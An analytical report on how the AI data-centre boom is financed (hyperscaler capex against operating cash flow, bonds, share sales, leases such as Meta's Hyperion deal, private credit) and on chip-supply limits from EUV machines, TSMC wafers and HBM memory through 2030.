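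If better collateral let the lender recover 80% of the loan instead of 40%, the lender would need to charge only 11% interest. But a chip that loses a quarter of its value every year is worth 32% of its original price after four years. Van Nieuwerburgh compares loans against chips with aircraft leasing, where lenders can count on the aircraft to earn income for a long time. Chips have shorter lives, and their value depends on how AI models develop.

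Even loans to the strongest companies worry some investors. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) reports that Howard Marks of the investment firm Oaktree questioned whether lenders should accept 30 years of technological uncertainty for about one percentage point more than US government bonds pay. A manager at Schroders, another investment firm, avoided trusts that can swap the assets behind a loan every few years, because she found them hard to assess.

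### Operating cash flow

The hyperscalers long avoided these problems by paying for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures in The Irish Times, the five companies' capital spending rose from 38% of this cash in 2020 to nearly 69% in 2025.

Epoch AI fitted trends to the companies' quarterly filings from the spring of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. The share of cash flow that capex takes therefore grew by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or 1.38, each year. Starting from 69%, it reaches 100% after t years:

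0.69 × 1.38^t = 1

t = ln(1 ÷ 0.69) ÷ ln(1.38) ≈ 1.15 years

A ratio for the whole of 2025 reflects the middle of that year, and projecting from there puts the crossover in August 2026. Epoch AI's own trend lines also cross around the third quarter. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier can move the crossover to anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter.

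Third-quarter filings are consistent with this estimate. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports the companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex. Amazon had a deficit of about $33.5 billion, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion. Together the four were $26 billion short.

Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* cites a Reuters tally of five companies, including Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion of operating cash flow, a shortfall of $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. The four companies other than Oracle had a shortfall of more than $14 billion in the third quarter alone, and Oracle was already spending more than it generated. The five together must therefore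 have had a small surplus in the first half of the year.

Epoch AI's trends for the individual companies implied that Alphabet would go negative in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both did so sooner. A single quarter can be unrepresentative, though. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of its own AI chips to sell to other companies. Microsoft's surplus was partly due to outside suppliers delivering some computing capacity late.

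Other writers date the crossover differently, mostly because they measure something else. Simone Lenzu of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York puts it in the third quarter of 2025 in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). Lenzu's list of major AI firms includes OpenAI and Anthropic but leaves out Microsoft, which generates a great deal of cash. This probably explains only part of the difference, since Meta alone still had $10.6 billion of free cash flow in that quarter. The five hyperscalers clearly had not crossed by then.

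The forecasts for 2026 differ over what counts as capex. Van Nieuwerburgh expected $801 billion, or 113% of operating cash flow. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reported a research firm's forecast that capex would stay just below cash flow. In July, the financial data company FactSet (2026) expected more than $690 billion of cash capex in the companies' 2026 financial years, but close to $800 billion for the calendar year with finance leases and customer prepayments included. These are 97% and 113% of the cash flow of about $708 billion implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, which would account for the disagreement.

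| Source | When capex passes operating cash flow | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty Street Economics | Third quarter of 2025 | "Largest tech firms"; its list of AI firms omits Microsoft |
| Epoch AI | About the third quarter of 2026 | Trends in cash capex at five hyperscalers |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 2026 as a whole | Forecasts for the same five |
| Saxena | Not quite in 2026 | A forecast for the largest cloud companies |
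| Financial Express | First nine months of 2026 | Reported results of the five |

*Financing the AI boom*, a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, noted in January 2026 that free cash flow had fallen below capex. Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capex is subtracted, so it falls below capex once capex takes more than half of operating cash flow. The finding therefore doesn't mean that capex had already exceeded operating cash flow.

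Companies can free some cash by paying less to shareholders, but the hyperscalers have nearly exhausted this option. In the first nine months of 2026 they cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. Ending the remaining buybacks and all dividends would have saved another $51 billion, less than a month of capex at the third-quarter pace.

### Bonds

Corporate bonds are the cheapest source of outside money. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* reports that the five hyperscalers issued about $121 billion of US bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and that they issued even more in the first half of 2026. FactSet estimates that new debt rose from 9% of their capex in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026. dWealth News' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt* reports that Goldman Sachs expects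 the share to reach about 35% in 2027.

Bond investors have supplied more capital than forecasters expected. In 2025, Morgan Stanley projected that corporate debt would provide about $200 billion for the hyperscalers' computing needs from 2025 to 2028. These companies sold more than $240 billion of bonds within 18 months, although some of that money may have gone to other uses.

Credit ratings limit how much the companies can borrow. FactSet put the five companies' total debt at about $700 billion in July. Each company except Oracle owed no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Those four could lose their present ratings if their debt minus cash rose above 1 to 1.5 times those earnings. Oracle has much less room to borrow. Because of its rising capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers, the rating agency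 S&P cut its rating in July to BBB−, one step above the grade that many institutions avoid.

### New shares

A company that sells shares never has to repay the money, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements thought share sales might not be timely or cheap enough to help because AI share prices were volatile. Five months later, Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares, which FactSet describes as a record for a listed company.

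Not all of that money was available for data centres. About $40 billion was for a programme of gradual share sales, mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, though this still saves Alphabet cash. The other $44.75 billion, including $10 billion from Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, was for general purposes such as AI capex. Alphabet spent more than that on capex in the third quarter alone.

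Meta announced an even larger plan in late October, days after reporting its first negative free cash flow in over a decade. According to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026), it offered about $35 billion of common and preferred stock and planned to sell up to $60 billion more once a new class of non-voting shares starts trading in 2027. Nvidia and two other chip companies were interested in buying up to $5 billion of the stock. If they buy it, some of Meta's spending on chips will return as investment from its suppliers. Their purchase would be weaker evidence of outside investors' confidence than a sale to a pension fund.

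Meta already held more than $82 billion in cash and securities when it announced the sale (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But when a company's share price falls, it has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its October results, and a fall of that size means issuing about 14% more shares.

### Leases and separate companies

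Hyperscalers can also let someone else buy the data centre. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift from hyperscalers owning most of their sites to leasing more of them from specialist developers, property companies and infrastructure funds. The hyperscalers still buy most of the chips with their own money. Banks and investment funds lend against the buildings, typically 70 to 80% of their value. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they rent capacity from hyperscalers and in effect borrow through them.

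A lease spreads the cost over many years but still commits the tenant to pay. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh cited an estimate that hyperscalers had $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which was not on their balance sheets. In July, FactSet put the off-balance-sheet amount at about $820 billion, though the two figures may be defined differently. Reported debt can be a small fraction of what a company has committed to pay. At the end of September, Meta had $81 billion of long-term debt and about $825 billion of commitments to future spending, which included purchases as well as leases.

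Most of the money for Hyperion, Meta's two-gigawatt site in Louisiana, came from bond investors. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion in 2025. Their joint company, Beignet, then sold about $27 billion of bonds to fund the project, which is worth around $30 billion. PIMCO worked on the bond sale with Blue Owl. Meta will pay rent to Beignet, which will use it to pay the bondholders. According to Bisnow, a property news outlet, only institutions with at least $100 million of securities can buy the bonds. These institutions often lend money that belongs to savers and insurance customers.

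Meta is the only tenant and has arranged five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. It can leave parts of the site at the end of any lease. Beignet would then offer them for sale, and Meta would pay the difference if they sold for less than a guaranteed price. Lenders therefore have to trust Meta rather than predict what AI will earn or what the site will be worth in 2041. S&P rated the bonds only one step below Meta's own debt.

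Meta pays for this flexibility through a higher interest rate. The bonds yield 6.58%, which Van Nieuwerburgh thinks is at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds. The difference adds over $5 billion in interest over the life of the bonds. In return, US accounting rules let Meta leave both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet, even though it will have to renew the leases or honour the guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh believes Meta's share price stays higher because it owns fewer assets, and that this is worth far more than the extra interest.

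Beignet's debt equals 90% of its assets, far more than a company with Meta's rating would normally carry, so a 10% fall in the value of the site would wipe out the owners' stake. 许 reports in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍* that the project's income should be about 1.15 times its debt payments, so it could lose about 13% of that income and still pay them in full. Lenders accept such a thin margin because of Meta's promise, which protects them only as long as Meta can keep it.

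Tenants in similar deals often take on even more of the risk. According to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, hyperscalers usually bear the cost of overruns and construction delays, and frequently pay property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. A separate company can therefore borrow money that its tenant would rather not borrow itself, but the tenant's credit still supports most of the loan.

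### Private credit, banks and sovereign funds

Private credit funds lend money from institutions such as pension funds and insurers, and negotiate each loan directly with the borrower. This suits data centres because the terms can account for construction delays and reliance on one or two tenants. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, found that these funds' loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit. It projected that these loans would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The average fund had only about 5% of its loans in AI.

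Private credit funds charged AI borrowers 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate and other borrowers 6.1, for loans of similar length. If these rates reflect the risk accurately, lending to AI companies is about as risky as lending to an ordinary private credit borrower. The companies' share prices, however, imply exceptional profits. The bulletin concludes that lenders may be underestimating the risk or shareholders overestimating the profits. Lenders and shareholders could also both be right, because a lender gains nothing from exceptional profits and only has to judge whether the borrower will repay. The comparison is imprecise because its AI category covers big data and cloud businesses in general, some of which own no data centres.

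Morgan Stanley expected far more from private credit, about $800 billion from 2025 to 2028, which is over a third of the $2.2 trillion that all private credit funds manage. S&P Global's *Data center risk if AI promises fade* warns that although many firms are eager to lend, only a few are large enough to join deals of this size.

Banks usually split large loans among several lenders. S&P Global (2026) found that the average bank loan on US data-centre property in 2025 was $1.2 billion while the median was only $40 million, so a few very large deals account for most of the money. GlobalCapital's *Data centre boom offers acid test for Europe's capital markets* quotes an estimate of $70 billion to $80 billion of US data-centre debt that only the project has to repay, up from about $5 billion four years earlier. Banks supplied much of this debt.

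Owners can also bundle rents from finished sites and sell investors a claim on them. Bespoke Invest's *Tracking Data Center Debt* counts 26 such deals in 2026, worth just $17.5 billion. Owners borrowed slightly more than half of the sites' value on average, which makes these deals safer than Hyperion's bonds. But a site needs tenants before its owner can do this, so the deals mostly replace earlier construction loans.

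No one has a reliable total for all this borrowing. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that complex structures like Hyperion's have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, with banks holding roughly half. That is many times the figure for any single type of loan, and the types overlap. Banks and private funds publish little about their loans, so it is difficult to calculate how much more they could lend.

Lenders may be lending against the same few tenants without noticing. A November 2026 paper by Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su, covered in Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*, models a weak AI economy. In the model, stopping missed payments from spreading between key companies reduced private losses by roughly 30%. The model does not estimate how likely such a downturn is.

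Investors may stop lending if they notice how much of their lending depends on the same hyperscalers. Speakers at an event covered by Octus, a credit news service, warned that investors who add up all these loans and bonds may find they have exceeded their own limits. One speaker replied that "price can also solve that", meaning that a higher return would persuade lenders to accept more risk. This works only if an investor can change its limits, which it can't do if its clients or regulators set them.

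Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, can wait longer for returns than most lenders, and some governments have strategic reasons to want a stake in AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. But these funds are not large enough to replace the hyperscalers' cash flow. A $1 trillion fund that put 5% of its money into data centres would provide $50 billion, which would cover about three weeks of hyperscaler capex in 2026. Countries that host the data centres may also restrict foreign ownership.

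### How much harder it became to borrow in 2026

The weakest borrowers had the most trouble. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips it owns, has no large older business to support it. IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* reports that insuring its debt against default cost about 8.55% of the insured amount per year in late July. Traders took that price to mean a 50% chance of default within five years.

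That probability depends on how much lenders would recover. If they got back 40%, they would lose 60% in a default, so the insurance price implies a yearly default rate of 8.55 ÷ 60, or about 14%. Over five years,

chance of default = 1 − e^(−0.1425 × 5) ≈ 51%

The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also want a profit. The insurance price does not show exactly what CoreWeave pays on its loans, many of which are backed by chips and customer contracts. But a lender that wanted a margin equal to that price would charge $855 million a year above the safe rate on a $10 billion loan, compared with about $100 million at the margin Marks described for hyperscalers.

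Stronger companies could still borrow easily, but investors had become less eager to lend. They ordered 2.5 times as many bonds as Amazon offered in its $25 billion sale, down from 3.2 times in March. They also demanded higher returns from Alphabet, Amazon and Meta than before. Stock investors reacted more strongly, and the Nasdaq 100 fell more than 5.8% in October as doubts grew about whether AI spending would pay off soon enough.

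### What the companies plan for 2027

None of this had led the largest companies to announce cuts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The total rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then narrowed to $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because of the late deliveries, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount.

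Amazon says it will spend significantly more in 2027 than this year's $220 billion. Alphabet's finance chief also expects a large increase but gave no figure, according to Arab 48's *"ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026). Meta declined to give guidance for 2027 and said only that it would keep investing aggressively. Yicai reports that the industry expects 2027 spending of $1.3 trillion.

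The four companies' statements are compatible with capex far below $1.3 trillion in 2027. They spent a little over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so their plans for the year leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Holding that pace through 2027 would make capex for the year 14 to 22% higher than in 2026, while reaching $1.3 trillion would require an increase of almost 80%.

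Analysts expect growth to slow. A Wells Fargo strategist quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027* said investors would soon start to consider 2027 a possible peak, and most already expected a meaningful slowdown in 2028. Economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics think shortages and higher borrowing costs will hold growth back in 2027, but probably won't derail the build-out as long as lenders remain willing and the companies expect exceptional returns.

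### A ceiling or a rising cost

Higher interest rates alone would not stop a hyperscaler from investing. If a company borrows to fund a third of its capex and lenders raise their rate by two percentage points, its average cost of capital rises by about 0.7 points. A company that expects AI to be very profitable will pay that. Meta's share sale and the demand for Amazon's bonds suggest that investors will still supply the money.

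The amount lenders would have to supply is a more serious concern. The table starts with capex and operating cash flow both at $750 billion a year, roughly as in 2026, and then uses Epoch AI's annual growth rates of 70% for capex and 23% for operating cash flow. It assumes that the companies start with $700 billion of debt and borrow the whole gap between the two, and it ignores the extra interest.

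| Years after the crossover | Capex | Operating cash flow | Shortfall that year | Total debt | Debt ÷ cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $750 billion | $750 billion | – | $700 billion | 0.9 |
| 1 | $1.28 trillion | $920 billion | $350 billion | $1.05 trillion | 1.1 |
| 2 | $2.17 trillion | $1.13 trillion | $1.03 trillion | $2.09 trillion | 1.8 |
| 3 | $3.68 trillion | $1.40 trillion | $2.29 trillion | $4.37 trillion | 3.1 |

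The shortfall in the first year is large, but hyperscalers could probably cover it with bonds, shares and leases. By the third year they would need $2.3 trillion of new money, more than all the investment-grade bonds that American companies appear to have sold so far in 2026. Those sales come to about $1.75 trillion, based on Bespoke Invest's description of the market as a hundred times the size of the $17.5 billion in data-centre deals. Debt would also exceed three times cash flow, well beyond the level at which rating agencies would downgrade the companies. Selling shares would reduce the debt, but shareholders would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in companies that used to return cash to them.

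If capex grew only 25% a year, the three shortfalls would total about $120 billion. Finance therefore limits continued growth of 70% a year, probably within two to three years of the crossover, but not a large, slowly growing build-out. Faster revenue growth would postpone the limit. The companies' operating cash flow rose 29% in the first nine months of 2026, above the 23% trend, but capex doubled in the same period.

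S&P expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by about 2029. For the hyperscalers to recover by then, their capex growth would have to slow sharply. If their capex reached $1.3 trillion in 2027 and their operating cash flow grew 23% a year from its 2026 level, capex could grow only about 2% a year from 2027 to 2029. If cash flow growth rose to 30% a year after 2027, capex could grow about 8% a year.

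Companies without strong credit will reach their limit earlier. One more downgrade could take Oracle out of investment grade, and CoreWeave already pays far more to borrow than a hyperscaler does. Laboratories can keep growing after their own lenders refuse them, but only if a company with stronger credit signs the lease. SpaceX will instead lease chips bought by an affiliate of Apollo Global Management, in a deal with about $40 billion of principal payments. In such a deal the lender bears more of the risk that the chips lose their value early, so it will charge more or lend for a shorter time.

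## How many AI chips can be made

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but other companies make them. Even a buyer with unlimited credit has to wait for those companies to build factories, which takes two to three years, but Amazon has finished a data centre in as little as eight months. Both figures come from Dylan Patel in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and data centres.

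### From lithography machine to server

Factories print circuits onto silicon wafers by lithography. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine light onto it through a mask, which works like a stencil. A wafer on the 3-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in use, goes through about 70 of these steps, and about 20 need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of EUV machines (Euronext, 2026). Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million. ASML takes it apart for shipping and reassembles it at the customer's factory, which takes many months. The company shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to ship about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

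The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to make processors. According to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), every leading AI chip passes through its factories. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC will put $60 billion to $64 billion into capital spending in 2026, compared with about $100 billion over the previous three years combined. Wallstreetcn's account of TSMC's October investor call lists nearly 25 building projects. A second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. According to United Daily News, TSMC expects to more than double its capacity on the newer 2-nanometre process in 2027.

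An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. SK Hynix supplies about 57% of HBM, and Samsung and Micron are the other main producers. Samsung's next large memory factory and Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima are both expected to open in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026).

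Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one working chip. TSMC's process, CoWoS, is the most widely used. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that TSMC was expanding its CoWoS capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 at the end of 2024, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. At that rate, capacity would reach about 87,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026.

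Finally, manufacturers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards, many of which come from China, and build them into servers. The chips can still sit unused until a building or a power connection is ready, which is one reason millions of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running.

| Step | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
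| EUV machines | ASML | Years, because of specialised suppliers | 48% more machines than in 2025 |
| Processors | TSMC | 2–3 years per factory | TSMC's dollar revenue up 44%, including phone chips and price changes |
| HBM and other DRAM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 2 years per factory | SK Hynix's capex up at least a third |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Less than for a chip factory | 60% planned in 2024 |
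| Data centres | Hyperscalers and developers | Sometimes under a year | Largest site's computing power recently up 3.3x a year |

The growth figures measure different things, so they cannot show which step is slowest. SK Hynix's capital spending, for example, will mostly raise output in later years.

### Converting wafers into FLOP

A limit on wafers becomes a limit on compute through this formula:

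compute = wafers × usable chips per wafer × FLOP per second per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that TSMC could process 2.2 million wafers a year on its 5- and 3-nanometre lines, and assumed that about 20% of leading-edge wafers would go to data-centre processors. That makes 440,000 wafers. The largest chip a lithography machine can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60. Suppose that half of them work, and that each matches an H100 at 8-bit precision. If all of one year's chips run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, they perform

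440,000 × 30 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The assumption that half the chips on a wafer work is rough. Epoch AI calculated that 2 million H100s would take about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity, which implies at least 18 usable chips per wafer. The number of chips that can be made could therefore be 40% lower than estimated here, or up to twice as high if every chip works.

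No laboratory will get every chip, but one with 20% of them could do a training run of about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 36 times the size of Grok 4's. If the largest training run grows 5x a year, it will reach that size about 2.2 years after Grok 4.

The formula also assumes there is enough memory and packaging for every processor. The 440,000 wafers yield 13.2 million processors, but if there is only enough HBM for 8 million, the other 5.2 million cannot be used until more memory is available. The largest possible run on all the usable chips then falls to about 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and extra wafers would not raise it.

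### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate and the chips sold since

In 2024 Epoch AI used a more detailed version of this method to estimate how large a training run the chip supply would allow in 2030. TSMC's forecast of demand for AI servers, adjusted for rising prices, implied that the number of processors would grow about 35% a year. AMD's forecast implied about 60%, and packaging capacity had recently grown 30 to 100% a year. Epoch AI therefore assumed growth of 30 to 100% a year.

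Epoch AI checked its estimate against the supply of wafers. Leading-edge production of 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month, growing 5 to 20% a year, would total 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. It then assumed that one laboratory would hold 10 to 40% of the world's chips, use about 80% of them for training, and run them for two to nine months.

Epoch AI's median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a single training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Its estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million chips, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If TSMC used all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below for AI processors, a single run could reach 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI considered packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main constraints and expected wafers to be plentiful in the near term.

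Sales have since been higher than the study's starting figures suggested. The study cited projections of 1.5 to 2 million H100s for 2024. Growth of 30 to 100% from the upper figure would give 2.6 to 4 million in 2025, but Epoch AI later counted roughly 13 million H100-equivalents added worldwide that year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later count includes Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and other companies' chips, and a newer chip can count as more than one H100.

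Growth rates are also hard to compare, because the study projected numbers of processors while the sales series measures computing power. Computing power sold has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Matching that growth would require doubling the number of processors each year, the top of the study's range, if each processor became 25% more powerful annually, but only about 30% more processors each year, the bottom of the range, if each became 90% more powerful.

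Reaching the median estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run would still take several more years of rapid growth in chip sales. If one laboratory holds a quarter of the world's chips and trains on 80% of those, the world total must be 500 million. The total was 20 million at the end of 2025, and sales that year were 13 million. Annual sales would have to grow about 75% a year for the total to reach 500 million by the end of 2030. If sales grew 2.5x a year, it would reach 500 million in 2029. If they grew 50% a year, the total at the end of 2030 would be about 280 million, enough for a run on 55 million chips, which is below the median but well within the estimated range.

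Google's TPUs depend on the same supply chain as Nvidia's chips, including TSMC's wafers and CoWoS packaging. According to Patel, Google sold about a million of its latest TPUs to Anthropic and later asked TSMC for more, but TSMC could offer only 5 to 10% extra for 2026. Google has had to install many Nvidia chips because it cannot get enough TPUs. More TPUs will therefore increase the world's total computing power only if TSMC and the memory makers expand production, or if TPUs get more computation out of the same wafers and memory.

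Epoch AI underestimated how much wafer supply would limit AI chip production. Patel's interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would take over 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. Epoch AI's study mentioned that AI might come to dominate the newest processes, as Apple did in 2023, but left this possibility out of its main projection.

### The memory shortage

HBM was the constraint that the study identified most accurately, although the shortage has spread to all DRAM. A wafer of HBM holds a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM made for an AI chip displaces three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for phones and computers. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said in March 2026 that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% short of demand and that securing more wafers takes at least four to five years.

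In the March interview, Patel put the price of DRAM at about $12 a gigabyte, up from $3 or $4. He estimated that this adds about $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. Gartner, a research firm, expected combined prices of DRAM and solid-state drives to rise 130% by the end of 2026, and expected PC shipments to fall 10.4% and smartphone shipments 8.4%. Patel expected smartphone shipments to fall much further, from 1.1 billion to perhaps 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. Most of the cuts would be in cheap models, which contain less memory, so halving the number of phones would free much less than half the memory that phones use.

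SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. By late October it had long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company has an interest in telling customers to sign early. Investors seem less sure, since its shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak on fears that AI spending would slow. But the forecast is plausible for the next year or two, because factories that haven't been built yet can't add much memory before 2028.

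AI chips could use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, which would give three to four times as many bits per wafer, but the memory would be much slower. A latest-generation HBM stack transfers roughly 2.5 terabytes a second, over 2,048 connections that each carry about 10 billion bits a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of the chip's edge provides 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel argues that speed matters even for AI agents working on their own, because the most valuable tasks are also urgent and customers do not want a slower model, even if it is cheaper.

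### Patel's case that EUV machines become the final limit

Patel argues that factory space is the main shortage in 2026 and 2027, and that by 2028 or 2029 the limit will be ASML, which makes EUV lithography machines. By his count, one gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, requires about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. The 3-nanometre wafers need 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million altogether, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

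He assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 exposures a year

2 million ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt a year

Patel rounds this to 3.5. He counts 250 to 300 machines already in factories and expects ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. The total would then be about 700, enough for 200 GW of chips a year if every machine were used only for AI chips. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of those machines.

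ASML now plans to expand faster than Patel assumed. ASML (2026) said in its second-quarter results that it would raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026) equates these increases to 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, which would take ASML past 100 a year about two years earlier than Patel expected. In October, ASML added that even this would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to build more in 2028.

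The table shows Patel's limit recalculated with ASML's plans. The calculation starts with 275 machines at the beginning of 2026 and, as in his estimate, all of them are used for AI.

| Assumption | EUV machines in 2030 | Wafers per hour | Limit in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 700 | 75 | about 205 GW a year |
| ASML's plan to 2028, then 110 machines a year | 755 | 75 | about 225 GW |
| ASML's plan to 2028, then 30% growth a year | 863 | 75 | about 255 GW |
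| Second row, with faster machines | 755 | 115 | about 340 GW |
| Second row, at the current model's rated speed | 755 | 230 | about 685 GW |

Higher machine production makes little difference by 2030 because most machines in use will have been made in earlier years. The speed of each machine matters far more. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and its next one, due in early 2027, at 260. Patel assumes about a third of the current rating. Some gap is reasonable, since older machines are slower and factories rarely reach rated speeds, but he also says he left out speed improvements for simplicity. The limit would be about two thirds higher than his if machines ran at half the current rating.

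Even Patel's limit would allow fast growth until 2030. He expected American data centres to add about 20 GW in 2026. If that rose to 200 GW a year by 2030, the power added each year would grow 1.8x annually. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that chips become about 1.28x as energy-efficient each year, so the computing power of new chips could grow 2.3x a year, close to the recent rate. If AI got only half the machines, the rate would be 1.9x. Both rates are somewhat too high, because the 20 GW leaves out data centres in other countries. Growth would become much harder after 2030, since 100 new machines would add only 14% to a total of 700.

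Chipmakers have several ways around the limit, but most are slow or costly. They could make AI chips on the older 7-nanometre process, which doesn't require EUV. These chips would do less computation, a model would have to be split across more of them, and time would be lost moving data between them. Patel thinks desperate buyers may use them anyway. Memory makers hope to stack DRAM cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would produce many more bits per exposure. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to manufacture many of them.

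ASML cannot simply double its output either. It depends on Carl Zeiss for lenses and on thousands of other suppliers, and each would have to train people and expand before ASML could. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand specialists at Zeiss work on the lenses.

### Why suppliers build less than buyers want

The machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while Patel estimates that the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. AI companies would rather pay more for those machines than go without them. But a chip factory takes years to build and then has to earn money for a decade or longer, so the supplier that owns it can lose heavily if the boom ends soon after it opens.

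Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, takes two years to build and operates for ten. It earns $6 billion a year during the boom and $1 billion a year afterwards. If the boom lasts four years from the decision to build, the factory earns $20 billion over its ten years, and the owner recovers the investment without interest. If the boom ends before the factory opens, the owner loses half the investment. An AI company that asked for the factory may lose nothing, unless it has signed a contract to buy the output.

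According to Patel, memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new factories for three to four years because prices were low. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, thinks demand will slowly decline or level off in the next downturn instead of collapsing, as 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reports. But the company says it will adjust the scale and timing of its investment flexibly, and it plans to return 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders, two and a half times the minimum it will spend on capacity this year. Much of that money comes from one-off investment gains, but the company could have spent it on factories.

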